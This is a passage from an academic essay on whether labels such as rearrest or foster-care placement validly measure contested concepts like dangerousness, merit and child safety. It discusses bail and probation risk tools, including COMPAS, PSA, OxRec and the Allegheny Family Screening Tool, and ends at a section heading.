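- Competition between the rival uses plausibly helps to keep the achievement alive or improve it.

Merit meets most of these conditions. It is a form of praise, it has parts that admissions officers rank differently, and it is open to change. A college in 1970 would not have listed writing free software among the achievements it hoped for, and a label based on past students' careers would miss the next new kind of achievement. Gallie treats reward for merit as one of two rival readings of social justice. The other is that everyone who cooperates should receive what a worthwhile life requires. A college that selects on merit therefore takes a side in the dispute over social justice.

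The case for calling merit essentially contested is weakest on Gallie's exemplar condition, because it's not obvious that everyone who argues about merit looks back to a common model. Gallie includes the condition to separate essentially contested concepts from muddled ones, where people use one word for two ideas. If one dean uses "merit" to mean academic skill and another uses it to mean having earned a reward, they could use two words and stop arguing about the meaning. Each idea might have its own defensible label, though the college would still have to choose which to reward.

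Dangerousness fits Gallie's account badly, since nobody regards it as an achievement. *A Theory of Measurement* (Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller, 2016) gives a better description. It distinguishes pinpoint concepts, such as age, which pick out one definite feature, from Ballung concepts. The term comes from Otto Neurath, a philosopher and sociologist who compared many everyday concepts to a *Ballungsgebiet*, a congested urban area with no clear edge. Things under a Ballung concept resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family, often with no feature common to all. Which features matter can depend on why someone is asking.

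Such concepts often give only a partial order. If one country does better than another on every indicator of health, its population is healthier. But Bradburn and colleagues hold that if each does better on some indicators, there may be no fact about which population is healthier. Danger seems to work the same way. Someone who often starts fistfights and someone who might set fire to an occupied building once are dangerous in different ways, and we could not determine which one is more dangerous even if we knew both futures fully. Anyone using a risk scale from 1 to 6 would still have to rate one above the other or rate them as equal.

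Bradburn and colleagues describe three ways to represent a concept like this. Researchers can choose one precise feature and drop the rest, keep a table of separate features, or combine the features into an index. They say an index creates a new, more manageable concept instead of informing us about the old one. Rearrest is an example of keeping a single feature. The table would be most faithful to the concept, but a court that wants to rank defendants by risk needs a single number.

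Alexandrova and Fabian raise another difficulty. Well-being is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. They use the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's definition, in which people apply a thick concept on the basis of facts, they draw conclusions from it about what to do, and their values determine what falls under it. Dangerousness fits all three parts. A judge cites facts to show that a defendant is dangerous and concludes that the defendant should be restrained. Whether reckless driving or drug dealing makes a person dangerous depends on which harms the judge thinks serious enough.

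According to Alexandrova and Fabian, researchers who want to measure a thick concept can turn it into a technical term, make the value judgment themselves, or leave the judgment to a legitimate political process that includes the people affected. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel defended something like the first option, arguing that a biologist can report that an animal is anemic by an agreed definition without saying that this is bad. A court could likewise define "dangerous" as "likely to be rearrested within two years". The label would then match the construct by definition, but "dangerous" would no longer imply that jail is justified, because nobody would have shown that a likely rearrest justifies it. *Judging facts, judging norms* observes that courts already use factual predictions about reoffending to reach normative judgments about bail. Under the technical definition, that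 step would need its own justification.

The political option is more promising. Alexandrova and Fabian tried it when they developed a shared conception of "thriving" with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) similarly suggests that designers imitate how society already works through contested concepts. A legislature could choose a meaning for danger, even though no inquiry can discover the one true meaning. People who lost the vote would then have a reason to accept the label, even if they preferred another. This weakens the claim that every label for a contested construct must fail. But legislatures often write "safety" or "character" into law and leave the meaning open, perhaps because they could not agree on anything more precise.

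Jacobs and Wallach set a less demanding standard, accepting measures of contested constructs as long as the developers state which understanding they have chosen. Otherwise people mistake a dispute about values for one about measurement. In their example, critics of COMPAS objected to the racial gap in how often it wrongly scored people as high-risk, and the company replied that a high-risk score meant the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Each side had a different idea of fairness, so better mathematics could not show which was right. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) adds that unstated choices of meaning are hidden in the measuring instrument, where outsiders have trouble challenging them. Stating the choice is clearly necessary, but it does not justify the choice. A court that announces that by "danger" it means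 any arrest at all still has to explain why it chose that definition.

*Position* (2025) notes that social scientists have been measuring contested concepts such as democracy, ideology and media bias for more than fifty years. This is good evidence that contested concepts can be measured. It is weaker evidence that the measurements can support decisions, because scholars can publish several indexes of democracy and let readers compare them, while a court has to give each defendant one decision.

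### When classifying people changes them

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people often change when an institution classifies them, whereas everything so far has assumed that they stay the same. People learn how others have classified them and behave differently as a result, and the classification then has to change to fit them. Hacking called this a looping effect.

Jacobs and Wallach describe a case of people reacting to a measure. Many US school districts rated teachers by changes in their students' test scores and used the ratings to decide who kept their jobs. Schools began to manipulate the scores and teachers taught to the test, so the scores now reflected test preparation as well as whatever they had shown about teaching before. Validating the measure before the districts adopted it would not have shown that it was still valid afterward.

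Predictions can also change the outcome they forecast, which computer scientists call performative prediction. Suppose a college tells a group of new students their predicted failure rate, p, and a high prediction discourages them, so that the actual failure rate is 0.1 + 0.5p. If the college predicts 10 percent, 15 percent fail. If it then predicts 15 percent for the next, similar group, 17.5 percent fail. With further updates, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 20 percent. The model now looks perfect, although only 10 percent would have failed if the college had predicted no failures. A useful forecast can also look wrong, as when a forecast of failure leads the college to provide tutoring and the student passes.

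The discouraged students are another case of missing counterfactuals. The college could withhold the forecasts from a random half of the students and compare the results. But looping effects may also change what people mean by the construct. If an admissions formula rewards certain activities for long enough, schools, parents and applicants may come to think that merit consists of those activities. The label would then agree with almost everyone's idea of merit, partly because the college had used it. Even with complete records, it would be hard to say whether the college had measured merit or redefined it.

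### Temperature, clear cases and purposes

One objection to this argument is that it demands a clear meaning too early. Cronbach and Meehl's example of temperature supports the objection, since scientists measured temperature long before they could define it. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science whose work Bradburn and colleagues draw on, describes how circular the task looked. To trust a mercury thermometer, investigators had to know that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, but to check that, they needed a thermometer they already trusted. They made progress by going back and forth between their definitions, instruments and theories, improving them together. On this view, rearrest is a crude early measure, like the first thermometers, and insisting on a definition first would have prevented scientists from starting to measure temperature.

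This reply is strong for something like a person's readiness to use violence. Bradburn and colleagues stress that a concept can start out rough without being a Ballung concept, since many pinpoint concepts in natural science started that way. If arrest records, hospital records and people's own reports of violence increasingly identified the same people as violent, that would be evidence that they were measuring the same thing. The reply is weaker for merit, because the deans could agree on every fact about an applicant and still disagree about how much weight each fact should get.

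The history of earthquake measurement suggests that a precise measure of dangerousness might leave out judgments about which harms matter most, which a court would still have to make. *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (Ohnesorge, 2025) describes the Rossi-Forel scale, an early ten-level scale whose criteria ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic". Seismologists later developed a precise measure of earthquake size by leaving the public's values out of its design. Ohnesorge uses this history to argue against Alexandrova and Fabian, whose measures of well-being have not, in his view, passed the tests that a true quantity must pass. His standard is stricter than a yes-or-no label needs, because it requires equal steps along a scale. Until a precise measure of dangerousness existed, courts would also be detaining people on a crude one.

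Defenders of prediction can also point out that contested concepts have clear cases. A man who has shot three strangers and promises to shoot more is dangerous on any reading of the word. Gallie's theory depends on similar agreement, since his disputants all accept the same exemplar. A court could restrict its label to outcomes that everyone counts as serious harm, such as killing or maiming. That would answer the objection about meaning for at least part of the construct, but it would not settle how likely such harm must be before a court may jail someone who has not yet caused it. A court also has least need of a model in the clear cases, because the hard decisions concern people near the cutoff.

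The strongest objection to the argument is that a label need only suit its purpose. Cartwright and Runhardt (2014), in *Measurement*, make this point about civil war, another Ballung concept. The usual definition requires a minimum number of deaths, but no fact of nature fixes that number. Researchers who want to prevent fighting may need a different definition from those who want to stop HIV from spreading during wars. Neither group has to find out what civil war really is, and by the same reasoning a court does not have to find out what danger really is.

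An institution can choose a label without settling what a disputed construct means if it can state its purpose without using that construct. If a court wants hearings to go ahead on schedule, it can use missed hearings as a label without any theory of dangerousness. If its stated purpose is the safety of the community, the dispute is now about the purpose instead of the label, because someone still has to decide which harms count and how much.

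## Dangerousness

Lawmakers have long treated danger as a reason to confine people, usually without defining it. A New York law of 1788, copied almost word for word from an English one of 1744, let two justices of the peace lock up anyone "furiously mad" or too disordered to be safe at large, and chain them if necessary. The task of deciding which harms counted as danger eventually passed to psychiatrists.

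### From commitment law to risk scores

Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* describes how psychiatrists came to predict dangerousness. For much of the nineteenth century, a doctor's signature was enough to commit a person to a US mental hospital. Courts and legislators later limited this power by requiring that the person be dangerous. Psychiatrists ran the hospitals, so predicting danger became their job. Steadman, who led several early studies of these predictions, found that psychiatrists had gained this role without any record of success at it.

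Courts gave danger more weight in the 1960s and 1970s. In Baxstrom v. Herold (1966), the US Supreme Court required a judicial finding of dangerousness before a state could commit a prison inmate to a mental hospital (Norko, *Dangerousness*, 2000). In 1972 a federal court in Wisconsin made danger to others the only ground for committing people against their will. The plaintiff's lawyer later told Steadman that his side had fought for this standard partly because no existing evidence could meet it (Steadman, *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, 2000).

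In 1974 a task force of the American Psychiatric Association (APA) described dangerousness as "neither a psychiatric nor a medical diagnosis" but a matter of legal definition and social policy, and warned clinicians not to assume that they could prevent future violence. The legal scholar Alexander Brooks observed in 1978 that legislatures and courts had never defined the term adequately, so each expert who testified used a personal definition. A judge might not know whether an expert who called a patient dangerous feared a murder or a shove.

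Steadman and his colleagues later divided dangerousness into three parts. Risk factors are the facts used to make a prediction, harm is the type and amount of violence predicted, and risk level is the probability of that harm. Suppose a court has records of 100 released defendants with similar histories, 8 of whom seriously injured someone within six months. From records like these, a model's developer can estimate the probability of such an injury and find which facts best distinguish the 8 from the other 92. But the records cannot determine whether burglary should also count as harm, whether six months is the right period, or whether an 8 percent chance is enough to jail someone.

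| Part | What a model can estimate | What the law has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | How strongly each fact goes with later harm | Which facts a court may hold against a person |
| Harm | Nothing, until someone defines it | Which acts count, and how serious they must be |
| Risk level | The probability of the defined harm over a set period | How long the period is, and what probability justifies which restraint |

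Steadman stresses that a risk level can change over time and is not a trait of the person. It is an assessor's judgment of how someone's history, condition and surroundings may combine to produce harm. Some tools cannot measure such change. Norko complains that the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide uses only facts about the past, so a patient can never appear less dangerous than on the day of commitment.

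### What follow-up studies found

The Baxstrom ruling gave researchers a rare chance to see what happened to people whom New York would otherwise have kept in maximum security. The state moved 967 patients from secure hospitals run by its prison system to ordinary mental hospitals. Two psychiatrists had certified each patient as mentally ill and dangerous, and the patients had been confined for an average of 14 years. Steadman reports that only 20 percent of them assaulted anyone over the next four and a half years, even counting assaults that caused no injury. The state sent 24 back to secure hospitals between 1966 and 1970.

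So New York had kept hundreds of people in maximum security who did not need it. The study is weaker evidence about psychiatrists' skill. Most of the patients were middle-aged by then, and they moved first to other hospitals, where staff could watch them. The study also had no comparison group of patients whom psychiatrists had judged safe, so it could not show whether those they judged dangerous were more violent than others.

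A second New York study had such a comparison. Joseph Cocozza and Steadman followed people whom courts had found incompetent to stand trial on felony charges, searching hospital and arrest records over three years for signs of violence. Court-appointed psychiatrists had judged some of these people dangerous and others not. During the first hospital stay, 42 percent of the group judged dangerous assaulted someone, as did 36 percent of the other group. Among those later released to the community, police arrested 13 of the 96 judged dangerous (14 percent) for a violent crime, and 11 of the 70 judged not dangerous (16 percent).

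Steadman concluded that the predictions were not accurate at all. That is a fair reading of the figures, but the groups were small. With a 95 percent confidence interval, the true rate of violent arrests among those judged dangerous could have been anywhere from 13 percentage points lower than in the other group to 9 points higher. The psychiatrists clearly had little skill at this task, if any.

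In 1981 the psychologist John Monahan reviewed the research and concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in at most one out of three predictions of violence. These predictions covered several years and concerned patients in institutions who had already been violent. The figure became famous but is easy to misread, as Mossman (2000) shows in *Assessing the Risk of Violence* using a Massachusetts study by Kozol and colleagues. Clinicians considered 49 patients dangerous, but courts released them anyway, and 35 percent became violent. Of the 386 patients whom the clinicians considered safe, 8 percent became violent. The clinicians were wrong about two-thirds of the patients they called dangerous, yet those patients were more than four times as likely as the others to become violent. Because only 11 percent of all patients became violent, even a fairly good method would have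 produced many false alarms.

Mossman calculated the AU-ROC for the four studies in Monahan's review that gave enough data. The values averaged 0.67 and ranged from 0.48, for the incompetent defendants, to 0.82. These figures are rough because each study recorded only a yes or no from the clinicians, so Mossman had to assume how they would have ranked patients on a finer scale. Steadman had also pointed out that Kozol's groups did not have equal time to reoffend. Some patients released against advice were free for 18 to 24 months, compared with 5 to 11 months for some of those released on advice. Clinicians probably do better than chance, but it is hard to tell by how much.

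The Supreme Court considered these findings in Barefoot v. Estelle (1983), a case about psychiatric testimony on future danger in death penalty cases. The majority called Monahan the "leading thinker" on the subject, while Justice Blackmun's dissent used his finding to argue that such testimony was wrong two times out of three. The APA objected that the predictions were unscientific. According to Norko, the Court reasoned that if psychiatrists could predict danger for civil commitment, they could do so for capital sentencing too. This is a poor argument even if the predictions are equally accurate in both settings, because a rate of false alarms that a court might accept for civil commitment could be intolerable for an execution.

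Researchers later improved both the measure of violence and the form of the prediction. The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study followed 939 psychiatric patients after they left hospital, interviewing them every ten weeks for a year. It counted violence reported by patients, by people who knew them, or in official records. Steadman, one of the researchers, describes a decision tree in which each answer determines the next question. About 18.6 percent of the patients were violent in the first 20 weeks. The researchers called a group high-risk if its rate was at least twice that, and low-risk if it was at most half. The tree placed 72.6 percent of patients in a high-risk or low-risk group. The rate of violence averaged 45 percent in the high-risk groups and 5 percent in the low-risk groups.

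This separation was much better than in the earlier studies, but it would probably be weaker among new patients because the researchers built the tree from the same 939 people. They also left more than a quarter of the patients unclassified because they thought any attempt to classify everyone would have modest success at best. Norko objects to the cutoffs. The tree classifies a group with a 39.2 percent rate as high-risk but not a group with a 26.9 percent rate, and he asks how a clinician should treat patients from the two groups differently. The researchers could define "high" for their study, but they could not determine from it how much risk should keep someone in hospital.

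### Arrest as a measure of danger

Courts that use risk scores need an outcome to predict that appears in their own records, and the statutes give little help in choosing one. Mayson's *Dangerous Defendants* examines 19 state constitutional provisions that allow detention before trial to prevent crime. Six require a risk of violence, ten refer only to "danger", "safety" or something similar, and three don't specify how serious the harm must be. Federal courts have counted drug dealing as a danger to the community. A developer who reads these laws could reasonably choose almost any crime as the harm, and many developers have settled for predicting any arrest.

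Mayson regards arrest for any offense as much too broad a measure of dangerousness. US police make about eleven million arrests a year, for anything from unpaid traffic fines to murder, and a third of arrests end in dismissal or acquittal. Police also disproportionately arrest people in poor communities of color for minor crimes. Her most important point is that the defendants most likely to be arrested again for any offense differ from those most likely to be arrested for violence. Even a tool that predicts arrests accurately will therefore pick out the wrong people if the aim is to prevent violence.

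The researchers who followed the Baxstrom patients had already encountered this problem. Police arrested 20 of the 98 patients who eventually left hospital for the community, but half of the resulting convictions were for public intoxication, disorderly conduct or vagrancy. When the researchers counted violence against people instead, they found 14 violent patients. Police had arrested seven of them for the violence, and hospitals had readmitted the other seven. In that group, arrest as a label would have included many people who had harmed nobody and missed half of those who had.

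Mayson recommends predicting arrests for serious violent crime. She concedes that false arrests and unsolved crimes distort this label, but considers it the best measure because convictions miss even more crimes. That seems right for a court that has only official records. The MacArthur researchers had better information because they asked patients directly, but a court could hardly rely on self-reports from defendants who know that an honest answer may keep them in jail.

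Tools also differ in what they call high risk, as figures from Mayson and from Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, show:

| Tool and group | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal pretrial tool, top bracket | Any arrest | Until trial | 10% |
| Florida pretrial tool, high risk | Any arrest | 6 months | 16% |
| PSA, high risk | Any arrest | 6 months | 23% |
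| PSA, high risk for violence | Arrest on a violent charge | 6 months | 8.6% |
| COMPAS, highest risk group | Arrest for a violent offense | 1 month | 2.5% |

The period matters as much as the outcome. If the 2.5 percent monthly risk in the last row stayed constant, the risk over six months would be about 14 percent. A judge who sees only "high risk" is not told which harm or period it refers to, and might reasonably imagine a much higher number than any in the table.

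### Predictions that outlive their conditions

A probability can also be wrong because conditions have changed since the developers collected their data. Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead*, call these outdated predictions "zombie predictions". Many US jurisdictions have adopted risk scores together with other reforms, such as drug counseling or text messages that remind defendants of court dates. These reforms should make release safer, but the developers built the tools with data from before the reforms, so the scores still reflect the old risks. A judge who sees an inflated score may order detention or an ankle monitor for someone who needed only a reminder.

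Koepke and Robinson's main example is the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool, released in 2012, a year before the state reformed its bail law. It sorts defendants into four categories. The table compares the developers' projections for the lowest and highest categories with what happened in two Colorado jurisdictions.

| Outcome and category | Projected | Denver 2013 | Denver 2014 | Mesa 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
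| Missed court, lowest | 5% | 7% | 5% | 7% |
| Missed court, highest | 49% | 20% | 23% | 15% |
| New offense, lowest | 9% | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| New offense, highest | 42% | 18% | 20% | 28% |

The tool greatly overstated the risk of people in the highest category. It is less certain that the reforms caused this. Denver placed 20 to 23 percent of its defendants in that category, while the developers had expected 8 percent, so the group may have included people like the developers' medium-risk cases. The figures also cover only defendants whom judges released. Koepke and Robinson acknowledge that it is unclear why so many people in Denver scored high.

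The tool still ranked people in roughly the right order, since those in the highest category did worse than those in the lowest on every measure. A test of ranking such as AU-ROC could therefore have missed the gap between the projected and actual rates. The order might be enough for a court deciding whom to supervise first with a limited budget, but a court deciding whether a defendant is dangerous enough to jail needs the actual probability. In most of the comparisons for the highest category, that probability was about half of what the tool projected, or less.

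Koepke and Robinson don't object to prediction itself. They want developers to use recent local data, keep comparing predictions with outcomes, and concentrate on the risks that matter most. These demands are sensible, but only the last concerns the choice of label. A tool trained on recent data about petty arrests would still predict petty arrests, though more accurately.

### How much risk justifies detention

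In the 1970s a defender of psychiatric predictions asked who could do any better. Steadman replied that psychiatrists might predict better than anyone else and still not be accurate enough to justify locking people up. The law therefore needs an absolute standard of accuracy as well as a comparison with other predictors.

The study of 98 released Baxstrom patients shows why statistics can't supply that standard. A simple rule, which flagged patients who were under 50 and had a more serious criminal history, picked out 36 people, of whom 11 became violent. It missed 3 violent patients. Using the rule would have meant 28 mistakes (25 false alarms and 3 misses), while flagging nobody would have meant only 14. But confining everyone the rule flagged could have prevented 11 of the 14 violent patients from harming anyone outside. Whether that is worth confining 36 people depends on how bad confinement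 is compared with the violence, and the data don't measure that.

Mayson asks what probability of what harm, over what period, should justify a given restraint. She found no statute that gave a number. To test people's intuitions, she imagines a state that runs a risk tool on everyone who visits the Department of Motor Vehicles and detains those with at least a 16 percent chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would find this outrageous, yet 16 percent is the figure for high-risk defendants in Florida. Mayson argues that there is no clear constitutional, moral or practical reason to treat a defendant differently from an equally dangerous person who faces no charge. A charge is not a conviction, and this type of detention is meant to prevent future crime, not to punish. A risk too low to justify jailing someone at the Department of Motor Vehicles is therefore too low to justify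 jailing a defendant.

Mayson's principle does not set the risk threshold. A defender of current practice could accept it and conclude that the state should detain more drivers, though few would. She proposes that only a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months should justify heavy restraints, and asks whether "substantial" means 5, 30 or 60 percent. In one of her worked examples, detaining ten people costs a little over $400,000 and an aggravated assault costs about $120,000, so detention would break even if each person had about a 34 percent chance of committing such an assault. She warns that the cost estimates are imprecise.

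Stevenson and Mayson read US constitutional law as requiring that detention prevent more harm than it causes, and as forbidding courts to discount the harm to the defendant, who has not been convicted. To avoid putting a dollar value on liberty, they surveyed people to compare the harms of jail and crime directly, asking, for example, how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a burglary. The median answers were one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery and a month for an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

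The consequence is easy to work out. Let p be the chance that a person would commit the crime if released, H the harm of the crime and D the harm of detention. Detention is justified only if

p × H > D

If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, D equals H, and even the certainty of one such assault could not justify a month's detention, because the two harms would only balance. Detaining someone for a month to prevent a crime ten times as harmful would require a chance above 10 percent. The highest COMPAS group has a 2.5 percent monthly chance of a violent arrest, which falls far below the threshold for an ordinary assault. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent offense that leads to arrest. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people who should be detained. Some reformers would therefore use scores only to release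 people.

Stevenson and Mayson's conclusion depends partly on the label. If police made an arrest for only one in four violent acts, the true rate could be nearer 10 percent a month, and the court would have to jail 10 people instead of 40 to prevent one act. A 10 percent risk would still be far below the threshold for assault, so the conclusion would hold even with a large error in the data. Doubts about the survey are more serious. People who imagine a day in jail may overestimate how bad it would be, or underestimate the effects of a robbery, but the answers of people who have experienced both support the same conclusion. The survey also leaves out wider effects, such as public fear and the cost of running jails. Stevenson and Mayson expect some of these to favor detention and others to weigh against it.

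A survey can inform but not settle a more basic disagreement about whether courts should weigh harms at all. Some legal scholars hold that a state may never detain responsible adults just to prevent crimes they might choose to commit. On this view, no value of p is high enough to justify detention, so even a perfect label would be useless for this purpose. Others think that an accused person has a weaker claim to liberty than a potential victim, which would lower the threshold.

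### OxRec in the Netherlands

Dutch probation services have used a tool called OxRec since 2018 when advising prosecutors and courts about suspects and offenders. It uses 13 characteristics, including age, drug use, income and a neighborhood score, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within one or two years, with separate figures for any offense and for violent offenses. The services used it about 44,000 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

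The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that the software had never worked as its designers intended. Programmers had swapped the formulas for people who had been in prison and people who had not. They had also entered the wrong weight for drug use (0.512 instead of 0.571 for general reoffending) and misclassified people who had spent less than six months in prison. The services had also chosen to leave out serious mental illness, so the tool treated everyone as if they had none.

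The inspectorate estimated that the flaws put about 21 percent of cases in the wrong risk category for general reoffending, usually too low, and about 6 percent for violent reoffending. To get the 21 percent figure, it ran the correct and the faulty calculation on every possible combination of inputs, about 2.9 million, and counted each combination once. Some combinations are common among real offenders and others hardly occur, so the share of people affected could be higher or lower. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), a press release, rounds the 21 percent up to about a quarter. Nobody knows how often the errors changed the advice or a sentence.

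OxRec also had a problem like the one Koepke and Robinson describe. Its developers at Oxford University built it with data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. The Dutch services applied it to a different population, which included suspects and people who had never been in prison, and changed the definitions of 11 of the 13 characteristics. When the developers tested it on Dutch records, the AU-ROC fell from 0.75 to 0.68 and the tool greatly overestimated reoffending. They lowered everyone's score by the same factor but kept the weights from the Swedish data.

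The services stopped using OxRec on February 12, 2026. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), they had corrected the swapped formulas the previous autumn and planned to resume once they had made all the improvements. In the meantime, probation officers would rely on structured professional judgment, with checks by colleagues.

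Correcting the code would not show that OxRec predicts the right thing. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid gives an invented example of the tool's output in which a person has a 36 percent chance of any reoffending within two years, rated "medium", and a 7 percent chance of violent reoffending, rated "low". Even if both numbers were accurate, a court would still have to decide which one bears on the danger to the public. The cutoffs are also a matter of judgment, and they come from the tool's developers, not from Dutch law. A person counts as high-risk above 50 percent for any offense but above 30 percent for violence.

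The inspectorate's framework covers human control, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, discrimination and governance, but has no separate heading for whether the predicted outcome suits the decision. The political debate has also focused on the model's inputs. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government maintained that using neighborhood and income can be justified under strict conditions.

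The label may be easier to defend here than in a US bail hearing, because probation officers recommend conditions, such as treatment or a ban from certain places, that are supposed to reduce reoffending. General reoffending is close to that purpose, although a probability of reoffending does not show which condition would reduce it. The same score would be much harder to defend as a reason for a longer prison sentence on the ground that the person is dangerous.

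### What better evidence could settle

A complete record of what people did would fix many of the faults in rearrest as a label for danger. A developer could use it to separate violence from vagrancy, as the Baxstrom researchers did by reading the files. The MacArthur study came closer to such a record than any court can, and found violence that would not have appeared in official data.

Even a complete record would not show what detained people would have done if released. Researchers could observe this for one unusual group because the Baxstrom ruling forced a state to move patients it would otherwise have kept. Better records and better evidence about what detained people would have done would help identify the risk factors and estimate the risk level, provided that someone had first defined the harm.

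The remaining disagreement is about which harms count and how much risk a person must pose before the state may confine them. A legislature could settle this for its own courts by allowing detention only for people with, say, at least a 30 percent chance of killing or seriously injuring someone within six months. Developers would then have a definite outcome to measure, and defendants would know what the court had to show. The law would also show how few people today's tools can place above that threshold. In figures Mayson cites, even defendants the PSA flagged for violence had only an 8.6 percent chance of arrest on a violent charge within six months.

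## Child safety

Missouri is trying to define child safety in law. In *Executive Order 26-17*, signed on August 25, 2026, Governor Mike Kehoe declared that the state's child welfare system lacks a "singular, universally accepted, and foundational definition" of child safety, so agencies and jurisdictions interpret it differently. He created a task force of officials, legislators, police, lawyers and private agencies and gave it until November 15 to propose a definition. On October 19 its members considered a draft bill. According to the Missouri Independent's *Missouri task force drafts new child safety rules for courts, caseworkers* (2026), the bill would give courts and caseworkers across the state the same rules for deciding whether a child is safe and what parents must do before a child can return.

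### Present danger and future risk

The Missouri Children's Division, which investigates abuse and neglect, has a detailed definition of an unsafe child. Under its *Child Welfare Manual* (2025), a child is unsafe if they are vulnerable to a threat in the household that neither the caregivers nor the people around them can control. The manual lists 13 kinds of threat, from serious injury to hazardous housing, and an "other" category that requires a supervisor's approval. Missouri lacks a definition that judges, juvenile officers and contractors also accept. The problem dates back to at least 2020, when a version of a House bill, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HB 1414*, called for the division and the state courts administrator to develop a joint safety assessment tool.

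The manual uses "safety" for whether a child is currently in imminent danger of serious harm, and "risk" for what may happen in the future. It defines risk in two ways a few lines apart, as the likelihood of "any future system involvement related to abuse or neglect concerns" and as the probability that abuse or neglect will occur. An angry neighbor's hotline call about a well-run home counts as system involvement even though there was no abuse, while a father's beating of his daughter counts only under the second definition if nobody reports it. A developer could train a model on the agency's own files to predict risk under the first definition, but would need evidence of harm from another source for the second.

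Removing a child can also do harm, which neither definition covers. The child may lose daily contact with parents, siblings and friends, and some foster homes are themselves unsafe. An agency's files contain very different amounts of information about these concerns:

| Concern | Example | What the files are likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| Present danger at home | A toddler can reach exposed wiring | A safety assessment, if a worker visited |
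| Future abuse or neglect at home | A parent injures the child next year | A new report, if someone makes one |
| Harm from removal itself | A child is separated from her brother | The dates and addresses of the placement |
| Harm in foster care | A foster parent neglects the child | A report about the foster home, if someone makes one |

Placement in foster care is easy to find in case files, but it is not the same as being unsafe. Under Missouri's manual, removal is the most intrusive intervention, and staff are to use the least intrusive one that will manage the threat. After finding a child unsafe, a worker can set up a safety plan at home, arrange a temporary stay elsewhere with the family's agreement, or refer the case for protective custody. A model trained on placements would count many of the children with safety plans at home as safe.

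Placement rates can also change when conditions in children's homes stay the same. Missouri has joined a national initiative that aims to have more than one foster home available for every foster child. KXCV (2026) reported a critic's worry that states could reach this ratio by redefining safety so that fewer children count as unsafe. If that happened, placements would fall, and a model trained on the new records would estimate lower risks for families whose circumstances had not changed.

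### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The best-known model in child protection is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in 2016 to help staff decide which reports to investigate. The county Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* explains that staff use it for "general protective service" referrals. Most of these concern neglect and similar problems. Pennsylvania treats allegations of serious abuse separately and requires an investigation whatever the score.

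The process starts when someone phones in a concern. According to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the same department, a call screener checks the information with the caller and in official databases, adds other members of the household, and looks up everyone in the county's data warehouse. The screener then generates a score from 1 to 20, and a referral that involves several children gets the score of the highest-risk child. In Statecraft's interview *How to Fix Risk Assessment*, a member of the county's team explains that the county wanted help because staff have about 15,000 referrals to sort, and for any one of them they may have only a brief account from a caller who does not know the whole story.

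The first version predicted two labels. One model estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did investigate. A second version, introduced in 2018, dropped the new-report label and kept placement.

Deaths and severe injuries from abuse would have been a more natural label, but the designers, led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan and the social work researcher Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had too few cases to model. Suppose that 15 of 15,000 referrals are followed by a child's death or near-death. Fifteen cases are far too few to estimate the weights of dozens of features. Even if a model flagged 750 referrals that included 12 of the 15, it would be wrong about the other 738.

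Placement is the better of the two labels the designers used. Anyone can phone a hotline, and in a bitter custody dispute one parent may report the other repeatedly. Placement requires more people to agree. In Kentucky, for example, most children in state care entered it after a report, an investigation that found enough safety concerns, a court petition and a judge's approval (Kentucky Legislative Research Commission, 2024). Call screeners do not make the later decision to remove a child, so a model that predicts placement does more than reproduce the judgments of the screeners who use it.

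The strength of this defense depends on the decision. An agency choosing whom to visit has some reason to start with families where a fuller investigation would probably reveal serious trouble. But using the same score to decide on removal would be circular, because the caseworker would be removing a child on the grounds that the agency usually removes similar children.

### Predicting what the agency will do

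A model of placement can be accurate without measuring danger. Suppose that children in two groups of families each have a 10 percent chance of being in serious danger. The first group has a long history with public agencies. Caseworkers watch these families closely and place 80 percent of the children who are in danger, but also 10 percent of those who are not. Caseworkers know less about the second group, and place 40 percent of the children in danger and 2 percent of the others. The chances of placement are:

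First group: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

Second group: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.058

A perfect model would put the first group's risk at 17 percent and the second group's at about 6 percent, although the children in both groups are in equal danger. More data from the same agency would only make the estimate of this difference more precise. The numbers are invented, but the problem is plausible because parents who use public clinics and benefits leave more records in the county's data warehouse than parents who pay for private doctors and therapists.

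Selective labels are a problem here too, because the records show placement after an investigation only for families that screeners chose to investigate. Once staff use the scores, the scores can also affect placements. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which showing supervisors a score increased placements among the children with the highest predicted risk. If developers later retrain a model on those placements, its training data will partly reflect the effects of the earlier model.

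Caseworkers do place children in foster care because of danger, so a model of their decisions should pick up some of that danger. The evidence above therefore doesn't prove that the Allegheny tool measures the agency's decisions instead of danger. Measuring how much danger the tool picks up requires evidence from outside the agency.

### Checking the scores against hospital records

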